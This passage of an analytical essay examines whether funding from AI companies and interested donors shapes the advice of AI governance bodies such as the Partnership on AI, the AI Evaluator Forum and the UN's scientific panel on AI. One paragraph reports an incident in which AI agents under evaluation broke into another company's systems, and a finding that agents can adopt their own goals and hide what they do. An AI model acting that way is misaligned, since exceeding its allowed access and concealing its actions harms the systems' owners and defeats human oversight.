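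OpenAI's case is more revealing because it is fairly blunt. After choosing to build its classifier, the company found that the Framework offered no guidance on who should have access to it. It also complained that PAI's recommendations on disclosure did not discuss trade-offs, such as accuracy against openness. The benefit it named was that writing the case had "prompted a helpful post-mortem exercise". Partnership on AI's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, the summary most visitors will read first, omits these complaints and says the Framework "provided OpenAI with guidance" on how to disclose responsibly.

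Leibowicz and Cardona praised OpenAI's frankness about its decisions on detecting text. OpenAI had explained that it withdrew a text classifier in July 2023 for low accuracy, and mentioned hiring a researcher in 2022 to work on text watermarking. It did not mention the text watermark that, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), it had built and withheld. The Framework covers audiovisual media, so OpenAI broke no promise by leaving this out. Still, a reader of the case would have thought the account of text detection was complete, and PAI had no power to check.

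The form encourages answers that credit the Framework. OpenAI's case follows headings set by PAI, including one for the Framework principle the company used and one for the benefits of using it. No heading covers what the company would have done without the Framework, which is what anyone measuring the forum's effect would most want to know.

### Evidence that a product or policy changed

Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) claims that a dating app got better at authenticating profiles, a newsroom better understood AI risks, a platform could explain synthetic media to its users, and a human rights group could better explain how artists should get consent. Three of these four effects are improvements in understanding or explanation, and PAI gives no measurements for any of them.

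The best candidate for a policy that the Framework changed is TikTok's. TikTok introduced a switch that creators use to declare AI-generated posts, and wrote in *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* that it had applied the Framework to its policies. Partnership on AI makes a more modest claim in *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, where the Framework supplied references on harmful uses and TikTok "responded to" its advice on disclosure. The Framework probably had some influence, but both organizations look better if it did, and no outsider has confirmed it.

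Most of the changes in this field have other possible explanations. Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and the New York Times began work in 2020 on what became C2PA, a technical standard for signed metadata. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on watermarking from leading AI companies, and OpenAI cited these in its case study. OpenAI started adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E images in 2024, after its case study had stressed how easily people can strip such metadata. This brought OpenAI closer to what PAI recommends, but OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* links the change to the C2PA standard.

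Meta's labels have a clearer history. Meta began labelling a wider range of AI content in May 2024. Its *Labeling AI Content* (2025) attributes this to a February 2024 recommendation from its Oversight Board, along with policy work and talks with unnamed outside groups, which may have included PAI. Meta created the Oversight Board to review its content decisions and pays for it, so the best-documented policy change here came from a body that depends on company money. This helps the supporters' case, because it shows that a paid adviser can change its sponsor's policy. But the Board was answering a specific complaint about an altered video of President Biden. It made one concrete request to one company, which then published figures on its progress, whereas the Framework addressed a whole industry in general terms.

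Meta's figures also show the limits of self-reporting. Over 29 days in October 2024, users saw AI labels on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content, but nobody can tell whether the labelling system works without knowing how much AI content went unlabelled.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tried to find out. In autumn 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly missed material made with their own tools. In March 2026 it repeated the exercise with more than 200 new images and videos, and Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gave these results:

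| Platform | Does it, or its owner, support PAI's Framework? | AI content labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | Yes | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube (Google) | Yes | About 50% |
| TikTok | Yes | About a third |
| Instagram (Meta) | Yes | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, noted in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. So labelling works when both the toolmaker and the platform do their part. Pinterest, the one platform outside the Framework, did as well as the best supporter. One outsider is too few for a reliable comparison, and the supporters might have done worse without PAI, but these numbers are no evidence that signing up made a platform more likely to label.

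A company can honestly report that it has adopted a practice that mostly fails. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the government, and they averaged 92% on watermarking and provenance. Companies with high overall scores tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That could mean that joining a body improves conduct, or that companies already willing to act are more likely to join. PAI's supporters had agreed only to report on their own practices, and Leibowicz told Indicator that the first audit "proves we need rigorous verification".

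### What a seat costs a charity

Critics of participation object that a charity gives up its strongest demands in exchange for access, and ends up endorsing labels when it wanted a ban. The Framework gives some support to this. Code for Africa, a nonprofit that studied an AI-generated video of a burning flag in South Africa's 2024 election, used its case study to argue for full disclosure of all AI-generated or edited content. Meta argued in its own case study that AI would soon be part of most content online. PAI's final recommendations were closer to Meta's position: prominent labels on high-risk content, subtler signals elsewhere and industry-wide thresholds for which edits matter.

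Meta may have been right. It had applied its first label, "Made with AI", to pictures with trivial edits, which surprised their creators. Supporters want companies to bring this kind of practical knowledge, but it also suits a company that would like to label less, and a forum can't easily separate the knowledge from that interest.

Charities also won some of what they asked for. Thorn, a child safety group, and researchers at Stanford argued that labels do little against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* therefore advised policymakers to act earlier, when companies develop, deploy and host the models. WITNESS proposed stronger guidance on consent when synthetic media depicts real people, including contact with relatives of the dead or missing, and PAI adopted much of it. These recommendations would place real burdens on builders,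 but none would take a product off the market, and WITNESS itself did not want consent to be mandatory in every case.

Supporters reply that a weaker rule in use may protect more people than a ban nobody adopts. This is correct, but a charity also has to ask whether the weak rule makes the ban less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban would prevent all of some harm and has a 30% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary rule would prevent 15% of the harm if no ban passes. Without the voluntary rule, the expected reduction in harm is 30%. With it, and with the ban's chances unchanged, the expected reduction is 40.5% (30% plus 15% of the remaining 70%). If the ban's chances fall to 20% because companies can point to the rule, the expected reduction is 32%, still slightly better than having no rule. If they fall to 15%, it is about 28%, and the charity would have done better to stay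 out. The two options break even when the ban's chances fall to just under 18%.

Leibowicz and Cardona write that critics accuse technology companies of promoting voluntary governance to hold off regulation, and add, "This is often true." But they argue that guidance tested in practice can inform later law. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output, and about 190 signatories have joined a code of practice on how to do it, according to *Watermarks Without Verification*. So voluntary labelling did not prevent compulsory labelling, at least in Europe. However, Leibowicz doesn't trace any legal provision back to the Framework, and a duty to mark content is the moderate sort of regulation that Ochigame expects companies to tolerate. Voluntary rules might still have weakened the push for something stricter.

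Staying out also carries a risk, because the forum may go ahead with only companies and governments in it. In July 2026 more than 30 organisations protested to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, about the AI for Good Global Commission it had just set up. The *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin*, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), criticised the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" in the commission. It asked for independent participation in the commission and permanent channels through which civil society could inform its work. WITNESS signed, as did two PAI partners, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data Privacy Brazil.

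The signatories called governments and industry "indispensable participants" and did not ask the ITU to remove the companies. They evidently think sharing a forum with companies is better than having no forum. They also complained of token seats, saying organisers too often invite civil society to observe, or to comment once the priorities are fixed. They did not request funding in the letter, although groups such as Digital Rights Nepal and the Women of Uganda Network would probably need some to attend a Geneva commission regularly.

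## The view that any interested funder raises the same problem

Foundations and governments could replace much of the company money in AI forums, and many critics of corporate sponsorship would welcome that. Other critics expect the change to help little because they see a danger in depending on any funder with a stake in the advice, and foundations, wealthy donors and governments have stakes too.

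People who hold this view agree on little else. Some think the charities warning of AI catastrophe are too close to AI companies to judge them fairly. Others, mostly on the American right, think these charities exaggerate the danger and help Anthropic get the regulation it wants. Both camps name some of the same organisations, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous new AI models are.

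### The AI Evaluator Forum

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that write standards for testing AI models from outside the companies. The nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum and more than 100 signatories asked every leading AI company to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like that of its own senior staff. They wanted these evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", which meant, at a minimum, that an AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's pay depend on its findings.

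Joe Bak-Coleman, who has also studied company ties in social media research, mapped the links between AI investors, charities, the Forum's members and former company staff in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. Much of the charity money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good and treats AI catastrophe as a priority. He allows a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

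Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight, a Forum member. He previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. The organisations publish these facts themselves. Bak-Coleman does not show that any evaluator softened a finding, and he says he is as concerned about public trust as about actual influence. He applies the test in METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He then asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity in the middle had a name like "Carboniferous Giving".

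The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Bak-Coleman himself describes the donors' money as nominally for guarding against AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalent in oil would be a Shell shareholder who pays for groups that investigate Shell, and who loses money if they find something bad. The shareholder's cause and financial interest conflict, and outsiders can't easily tell which is stronger. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He also calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims", so he would probably distrust these donors' priorities even if none of them had ever owned a share.

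METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, TIME reported. A map of connections shows this move through the revolving door as a link between METR and OpenAI, without the reason for it. But METR does depend on the companies for some things. It receives computing credits from labs it works with and early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

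People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, published in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) responded with a list of gaps in the standard, two of which directly concern funders. He says that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also requires an evaluator to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the company under test, but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI named the research firm Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025, as one of its assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

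He also found that one evaluator on an assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job, while the checklist truthfully recorded that nobody was working for both sides. He learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required.

Some observers see no great problem with the same evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the four assessors that OpenAI chose, including Goodfire, "credible partners". He complained that OpenAI had given them less access than its chief executive had promised.

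The Forum and Bak-Coleman disagree about which funders create a conflict of interest. The Forum's three specific conditions all concern frontier AI companies. A donor with a large holding in Anthropic could therefore pay for all of an evaluator's work on Anthropic without breaching any of them, although the letter's general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts might apply.

### The UN's scientific panel

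The UN's AI for Good Global Commission openly seats company executives. Common Dreams reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce would co-chair it and that Amazon's chief executive would join. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, was supposed to be independent, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel the first "global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind.

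A week later five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden disputed this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They noted that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund rooted in technology wealth) but gives no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They were at least as worried about governments, because member states appoint the experts and a political calendar sets the dates of the reports. Ukraine had already objected to Russia's nominee, saying that he managed a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

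Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They also disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their lab has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published the piece, has taken Omidyar money as well. Anyone who rejected all advice backed by an interested funder would have to reject this criticism too. But the outlet published criticism of a body that its funder supports, which is a small piece of evidence that a grant doesn't always prevent criticism.

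The accusation became sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed. Byline Times, the British outlet that ran the investigation, had made a similar charge against the UK government's AI taskforce in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This was a real concession, because the UN had previously called the panel fully independent. But a conflict of interest is a situation that could bias someone, so the acknowledgement leaves open whether any expert wrote something different because of a donor.

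The panel's work gives some reason to doubt the simplest version of the charge, that the panel wants to please OpenAI's backers. Four days before Ahmed's story, it released a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A panel trying to please OpenAI's backers would probably not have started with that incident.

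An effect on the choice of topics is harder to rule out. Tucker and colleagues had complained in July that the panel emphasized catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matched the research of some prominent members. Loss of control is also a subject effective altruist donors care about. But an incident had just occurred, which was reason enough to write about loss of control, and experts who have worried about a risk for years don't need a donor to suggest the topic.

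Government funding can raise the same problem without any private money. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government. In April 2025 that government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, and listed his role as chair as its first reason. He later joined the advisory board of a British funding programme that also funds a project he leads. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that nobody has been shown to check the roles in combination. Since Bengio was already chair, the contract can't have bought his appointment. It could only have given him a reason to stay on good terms with a government whose AI policy his report informs, and Kahl doesn't allege that it changed the report.

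### Groups that Anthropic's allies support

Critics on the right complain that interested funders make advisers too alarmed. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

The word "allies" covers links of very different strength. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), in the New York Post, reports that Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC (a US campaign group that can raise unlimited sums). *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. A company answers to its investors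 for what it spends, while an executive can spend his own money as he likes. An ally who gives to a safety charity out of fear of AI might have given the same amount if Anthropic had never existed, so proof that an ally paid does not by itself show that the company got anything for it.

The alleged motive is that regulation protects the companies that can afford to comply. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle. This is a reasonable suspicion about a company, but it would be stronger if the groups asked only for rules that would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum, at least, asked for the same conditions at every frontier company.

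Some critics also had political reasons to press the charge. A week after Crozier's story, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort by allies of President Trump to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from a group that campaigns against online censorship, compared AI evaluators to the "censorship industry". It called METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, and objected to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government, and to its chief executive's support for open borders. RAND's federal funding is a weak reason to suspect METR of favouring Anthropic, because in September 2026 Trump led the government and his allies were attacking Anthropic's chief executive.

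Bak-Coleman fears that evaluators like METR will go easy on the companies, while the Foundation for Freedom Online fears that they will become overbearing supervisors. Both could be right if METR were harsh about AI in general but gentle with Anthropic. Comparing its findings on Anthropic with its findings on OpenAI would test this much better than another map of personal connections.

### The OpenAI Foundation

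People answer Bak-Coleman by pointing out that a wealthy donor who moves shares into a charity no longer profits personally from them. But if the charity keeps the shares, its budget still depends on the company's value. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest example. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept formal authority over the business and a 26% stake in it. That stake makes up most of its roughly $130 billion in assets, which made it the largest nonprofit in the United States, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board.

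If a strict AI law cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $13 billion, assuming nearly all its assets are OpenAI shares. That is about 320 times the $40.5 million it gave to more than 200 nonprofits in December 2025. A forum could still record a grant from the foundation as philanthropic income. Measures like the Partnership on AI's split between corporate and philanthropic income would then make the forum look more independent, even though the money depended on OpenAI's success.

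Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, sees this link as the point of the design, because the foundation has more to give away when the company does well. Defenders of the design can point to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies and funds much research. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year. Because the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, it is exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out 5% of their assets a year, about $6.5 billion in its case. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

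The early grants don't look like an attempt to buy silence. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that campaigns for the foundation's independence. PICO got $450,000 in general support, with no limits on advocacy beyond the normal rules for charities, and its director said it would stay in the coalition and keep pressing. But in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, for internal messages about their organising and funding. OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk, but advocates considered the subpoenas intimidation. A small charity that saw both the grant and the subpoenas might reasonably decide that it was free to criticise OpenAI but that doing so could bring legal trouble.

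### Whether a company's stake is different

The best argument that corporate sponsorship is different is that companies have money at stake in a forum's recommendations. If a government follows a forum's recommendation and bans facial recognition, a company that sells it loses revenue. The Ford Foundation loses nothing, even if its staff dislike the recommendation. Regulators have long recognised the plainest form of this problem. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, quotes a commenter who called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software.

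AI companies also control access to their models. METR can apply to another foundation if one drops it, but nobody else can supply an unreleased OpenAI model if OpenAI stops giving METR early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also criticizes companies for often picking their own assessors. Bak-Coleman himself lists future access as a form of pressure that the Forum's standard can't address, and no foundation has comparable access to withhold.

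A company often cares less about the content of advice than a foundation does. A firm that sponsors a conference to recruit graduates may never read the papers, whereas a foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophe would probably not renew the grant of an evaluator who decided that the risk was negligible. Foundations openly choose grantees for their views, which is much of their job, so their funding may well have a stronger selection effect than a company's. Readers are also more likely to discount advice that a company paid for.

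The severity of the problem depends on how much a funder would lose from the advice and how hard the funder would be to replace. Companies usually have more to lose than other funders, and AI companies that control access to their models are by far the hardest to replace. But a charity whose budget comes almost entirely from one foundation could be more dependent than a forum with ten corporate members, and the OpenAI Foundation has a larger stake in AI regulation than most companies do.

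### Funders with opposed interests

Even if no funder is neutral, a forum could take money from several that disagree. This makes it less dependent on any one of them, because a body with ten equal donors can keep operating if one leaves. But their biases cancel only where the donors differ. If each funder has some bias that all of them share and some of its own, adding funders tends to average out the individual biases but leaves the shared bias unchanged.

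Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into one fund for outside assessments, because philanthropic support has been unpredictable and too small. An evaluator paid from such a fund would have less reason to fear any single company. But a rule that stopped the contributors from building larger models would hurt all of them, and pooling their money would not remove that shared interest. The UN panel's funders have a similar limitation, since three are high-income governments and the other is a private fund.

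The assumption that a forum averages its funders' views is also optimistic. If funders can object or leave, the forum can publish only what all of them tolerate. Suppose advice on AI ranges from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban), and a company tolerates anything from 2 to 6 and a foundation anything from 5 to 9. The forum can then publish only advice between 5 and 6. If it adds a government that accepts nothing above 4, it can't publish on the question at all, although its finances are now safer.

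The same funders would produce a wider debate by paying separate groups, since the public would then hear everything from 2 to 9. Similarly, in a 2026 Democratic contest in New York, groups affiliated with Anthropic put about $10 million behind Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, and a group linked to OpenAI attacked him. He lost, but voters had heard from both sides of the industry. But neither side has any reason to pay for a campaign to stop building frontier models, or for one to win the ban on biometric surveillance that Access Now wanted. Groups with such demands need a funder that loses nothing if they succeed, such as a foundation without AI shares. No pool of AI companies meets that condition, however many of them contribute.

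## Whether AI forums' advice follows their sponsors' interests

If sponsors influence a forum's advice, their influence should be strongest where the advice could cost them money. One way to test this is to compare what a forum published on a subject where its sponsors had a product to protect with what it published on a subject where they had none. People who believe sponsors capture forums would expect weak advice, or none, on the sponsors' own products, while people who want companies to take part would expect the forum's most specific advice there, because companies know most about what they sell.

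A forum that publishes nothing about a product its sponsors profit from may be protecting them, or its members may be deadlocked. These products are often the ones campaigners most want to stop, so members will disagree about them more. Early drafts help distinguish the two explanations, because they show how the text changed and sometimes who pushed for the changes.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has published on two subjects that make a good comparison. In 2018 and 2019 it gave advice on software that scores defendants before trial, which none of its major member companies sold. In 2020 it published material on facial recognition, which several of them sold. The European Union's expert group on AI, a government body with many company members, is another useful case because outsiders can compare successive drafts of its text.

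### The statement on California's bail bill

California's Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10) aimed to abolish cash bail, under which defendants pay to stay out of jail until trial. Judges would instead rely more on risk assessment tools, programs that use facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The bill required the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, to address bias in these tools. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked its academic members to help write a joint statement to the council, telling the members there was "room to impact this legislation", according to Ochigame's account in The Intercept.

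The draft took for granted that courts would use risk assessment tools. PAI's staff listed "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", including requirements on sampling bias, the choice of what to predict, user training and record-keeping. In December Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues, who opposed the tools altogether, objected. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting it as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another called the statement "weak". The underlying problem is that the tools learn from arrest and conviction records, which reflect whom the police chose to stop as well as who committed crimes, so better statistics from the same records would keep that distortion. A coalition of grassroots groups, including Black Lives Matter, was making this argument in California at the time.

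PAI's staff answered the critics by adding a sentence to the final version, noting that many experts inside and outside PAI thought a person "can never justly be detained" on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". It was a small one, since it reported other people's opinion and left the list of requirements in place. Still, the sentence brought the text closer to the critics' position, on a subject where no major sponsor had a reason to push back. Ochigame quotes the emails, but he was a party to the dispute, so his account may be one-sided.

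### The ten requirements

The Partnership on AI (PAI) published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in April 2019. PAI's staff wrote it with suggestions or drafting from 30 to 40 of the 80-odd member organisations, and warned readers not to attribute its views to any one of them. The staff listed ten "largely unfulfilled" requirements that jurisdictions should address before using the tools any further.

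Some of the requirements are statistical. A tool can be accurate, correctly predicting the data its makers held back for testing, but not valid, because its scores don't match what happens in the world. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, a tool could predict arrests well but crime badly. Other requirements concern the judges and clerks who use the tools, who need training and an indication of how uncertain each score is. The rest are about governance, such as letting outside researchers and advocates inspect the data and the software.

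The staff also questioned whether a court may lock someone up based on a risk score, which depends on how other people with similar records behaved. More data would not remove this difficulty.

PAI concluded that courts should not use the tools alone to detain anyone or keep anyone in detention, but might reasonably use them to release more people automatically. An "overwhelming majority" of the experts PAI consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready to help decide on detention without an individual hearing. Members disagreed about whether any future tool could be. According to VentureBeat, some thought nobody could ever remove historical bias from the data, while others thought the tools could do better than biased judges. PAI published its report despite this disagreement and recorded both views in it.

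Many specialists ask whether a tool does better than judges do now. In 2019, PAI said policymakers should, where they can, ask whether it does better than other possible reforms, which might cost less or avoid sacrificing civil rights. Policymakers who make this comparison could conclude that courts should not buy the tools at all. Ochigame's colleagues had complained that the 2018 draft made the issue look purely technical, and PAI's recommendation partly addressed that complaint.

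Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, told VentureBeat that no available tool met PAI's requirements. Taken literally, the advice therefore amounts to a moratorium until one does. But PAI did not use that word, named no companies and did not assess any particular state or county. It asked jurisdictions to "weigh heavily" the requirements as well as to address them, so a court could claim to have weighed them and keep using its tool. VentureBeat later wrote that PAI had opposed algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, which is broader than what PAI had written.

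The reaction of Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, points the same way. It had more at stake than any of PAI's founding companies, because it had created the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial tool, and had invested millions in research on the subject. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), published within about a week, agreed with the report's principles and called the recommendations "an important step forward". The statement noted that Arnold Ventures already published the factors and formula behind its tool, but did not mention that the requirements were largely unfulfilled. An organisation that expected PAI's report to end the use of its tool would probably have been less pleased. But Arnold Ventures wanted fewer people in jail, and PAI had accepted that courts might use the tools for releasing people, so its support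 may have been straightforward.

PAI recommended conditions rather than a ban even where its sponsors had no product to protect. If it also recommends conditions for a technology its sponsors sell, the moderate tone alone is not evidence that they asked for it, because PAI's staff write that way regardless.

Ochigame could reply that the sponsors had an indirect stake. In 2018 Facebook announced Fairness Flow, a tool to "search for bias", and IBM released a similar one called AI Fairness 360. Both companies were promoting the idea that engineers can find bias and fix it. If PAI had reported that no adjustment could make the tools used in courts fair, it would have undermined that idea well beyond the courts. This is a reasonable point, but PAI came fairly close to reporting that. It wrote that many of its concerns apply to "any attempt to use existing criminal justice data to train statistical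 models". A sponsor trying to protect the idea would probably have objected to this sentence.

### Facial recognition

Several of PAI's founding companies sold facial recognition, which had a much larger market than pretrial software. In 2020 PAI produced an educational resource on the technology for policymakers and the public. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the resource took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition. PAI had set ten requirements for pretrial software, but the resource set none for facial recognition and made no recommendation about police use.

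Members had very different views. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans in cities, states and Congress, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the world's best-known vendors. When Access Now resigned that October, it gave the lack of support for a ban as one reason.

PAI published its sternest advice on a product its sponsors did not sell, and it explained a product they did sell without judging it. At first glance, this contrast is what the capture view predicts. VentureBeat's reporting adds two more subjects from the same period, and PAI's later framework on synthetic media adds a fifth.

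| Subject | What the founding companies had at stake | What PAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk assessment | No product of their own | Ten requirements, and advice not to detain people on a score alone |
| Facial recognition | Several sold it | Educational resource, no position on use |
| Visas for AI researchers | Easier hiring | Urged governments to create them |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | Their market position | No research or steering committee by October 2020 |
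| Synthetic media | They build the tools and run the platforms | Voluntary practices on consent and labelling |

The visas PAI asked for would have suited the companies, but universities hire foreign researchers too, and a charity with no corporate members might have made the same request. The gap in PAI's work on corporate power is more striking. A House of Representatives subcommittee had just spent 16 months investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, and had concluded that they were monopolies that relied partly on AI to extend their advantage. PAI had an initiative on sharing the wealth from AI more widely, but it did not address whether the companies were too big.

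Synthetic media is the exception to the pattern, because there PAI gave detailed advice on products its sponsors sell. Supporters of giving companies seats would expect this, but the advice covered how to offer the products, not whether to offer them. PAI came close to advising against the use of a technology on only one subject in the table, and its founders had nothing to sell in that area.

Five subjects are too few to settle the question, and they are not a fair sample. Critics and reporters raised several of them because they looked suspicious. A proper test would cover everything PAI published, including subjects nobody has complained about.

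### Why PAI took no position

PAI's silence on facial recognition has at least three possible explanations, and they overlap more than people on either side admit.

The sponsors may have wanted PAI to stay silent on police use of facial recognition, since a paper advising against it could have strengthened the campaigns for bans and cost Amazon and Microsoft sales. No public record shows a company asking PAI to avoid the subject, however. In June 2020 both companies announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to the police, so for the next few months a PAI paper calling for a pause in police use would have recommended roughly what they were already doing. PAI still had no position in October. This is mild evidence that something besides concern about lost sales was holding it back, though a company that has paused its sales may still not want a forum to recommend that it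 stop permanently.

Alternatively, PAI may have been unable to get its members, by then more than 100, to agree. Terah Lyons, PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that reaching consensus among such different organisations takes time. The ACLU and Amazon, for example, would probably not have agreed on a statement about police use.

PAI does not need every member's signature, which weakens this explanation. At most half of its members contributed to the 2019 report. According to PAI, when the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on AI, PAI's staff wrote the response themselves and added that it should not be taken as any particular member's view. They could have treated facial recognition the same way, by listing minimum requirements for police use and noting that several members wanted a ban.

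A company that sold the technology would have disliked that paper, but the charities might have disliked it just as much. Someone who wants a ban sees a list of conditions as a defeat, because it implies that police may use the technology once they meet the conditions. Ochigame's colleagues had objected to the S.B. 10 draft for this reason. Silence may have been the outcome that the fewest members minded, and having companies as members could have been enough to produce it.

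Lyons gave a third explanation, about PAI's purpose. She said it assessed each topic to see where it could have the most impact. It was not always "in the best position to take a stance", she said, but it could still help by making debates better informed, much as she had told Congress in 2018.

PAI had some reason to treat S.B. 10 and facial recognition differently. S.B. 10 had given a state body the technical task of dealing with bias in a set of tools, and PAI's members included many people who knew how to do that. By 2020 the main question about facial recognition was whether to ban it. Expertise in machine learning helps less with that question, and several large campaigning groups were already arguing about it in public. But in 2018 PAI's staff had openly sought influence when they saw a chance to affect legislation. In the 2019 report they described PAI as making "independent determinations"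 that members contribute to but never dictate. If that was accurate, PAI could also have made a determination about facial recognition.

Choosing subjects by likely impact can also favor sponsors' interests, even if nobody is thinking about money. PAI has the most impact where its corporate members will act on its advice, and they are least likely to act on advice to give up a product. A conscientious director who wanted results would therefore avoid subjects that might call for such advice.

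Xiang's reasons for starting with criminal justice made the choice look ordinary. When VentureBeat pointed out that the sale of facial recognition software was getting more headlines, she said that questions of bias mattered most in criminal justice, because people's liberty was at stake and the government was making the decisions. This is true, and nothing suggests that she said it for a sponsor's benefit. But police use of facial recognition also involves the government and people's liberty, so her reasons don't explain why criminal justice got ten requirements and facial recognition got none.

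Consensus seems to me the most likely main cause, with companies influencing the advice more through their seats than through their dues. The evidence cannot rule out a direct effect of the money, because members disagreed most on the subjects where sponsors had the most to lose.

### The EU's expert group

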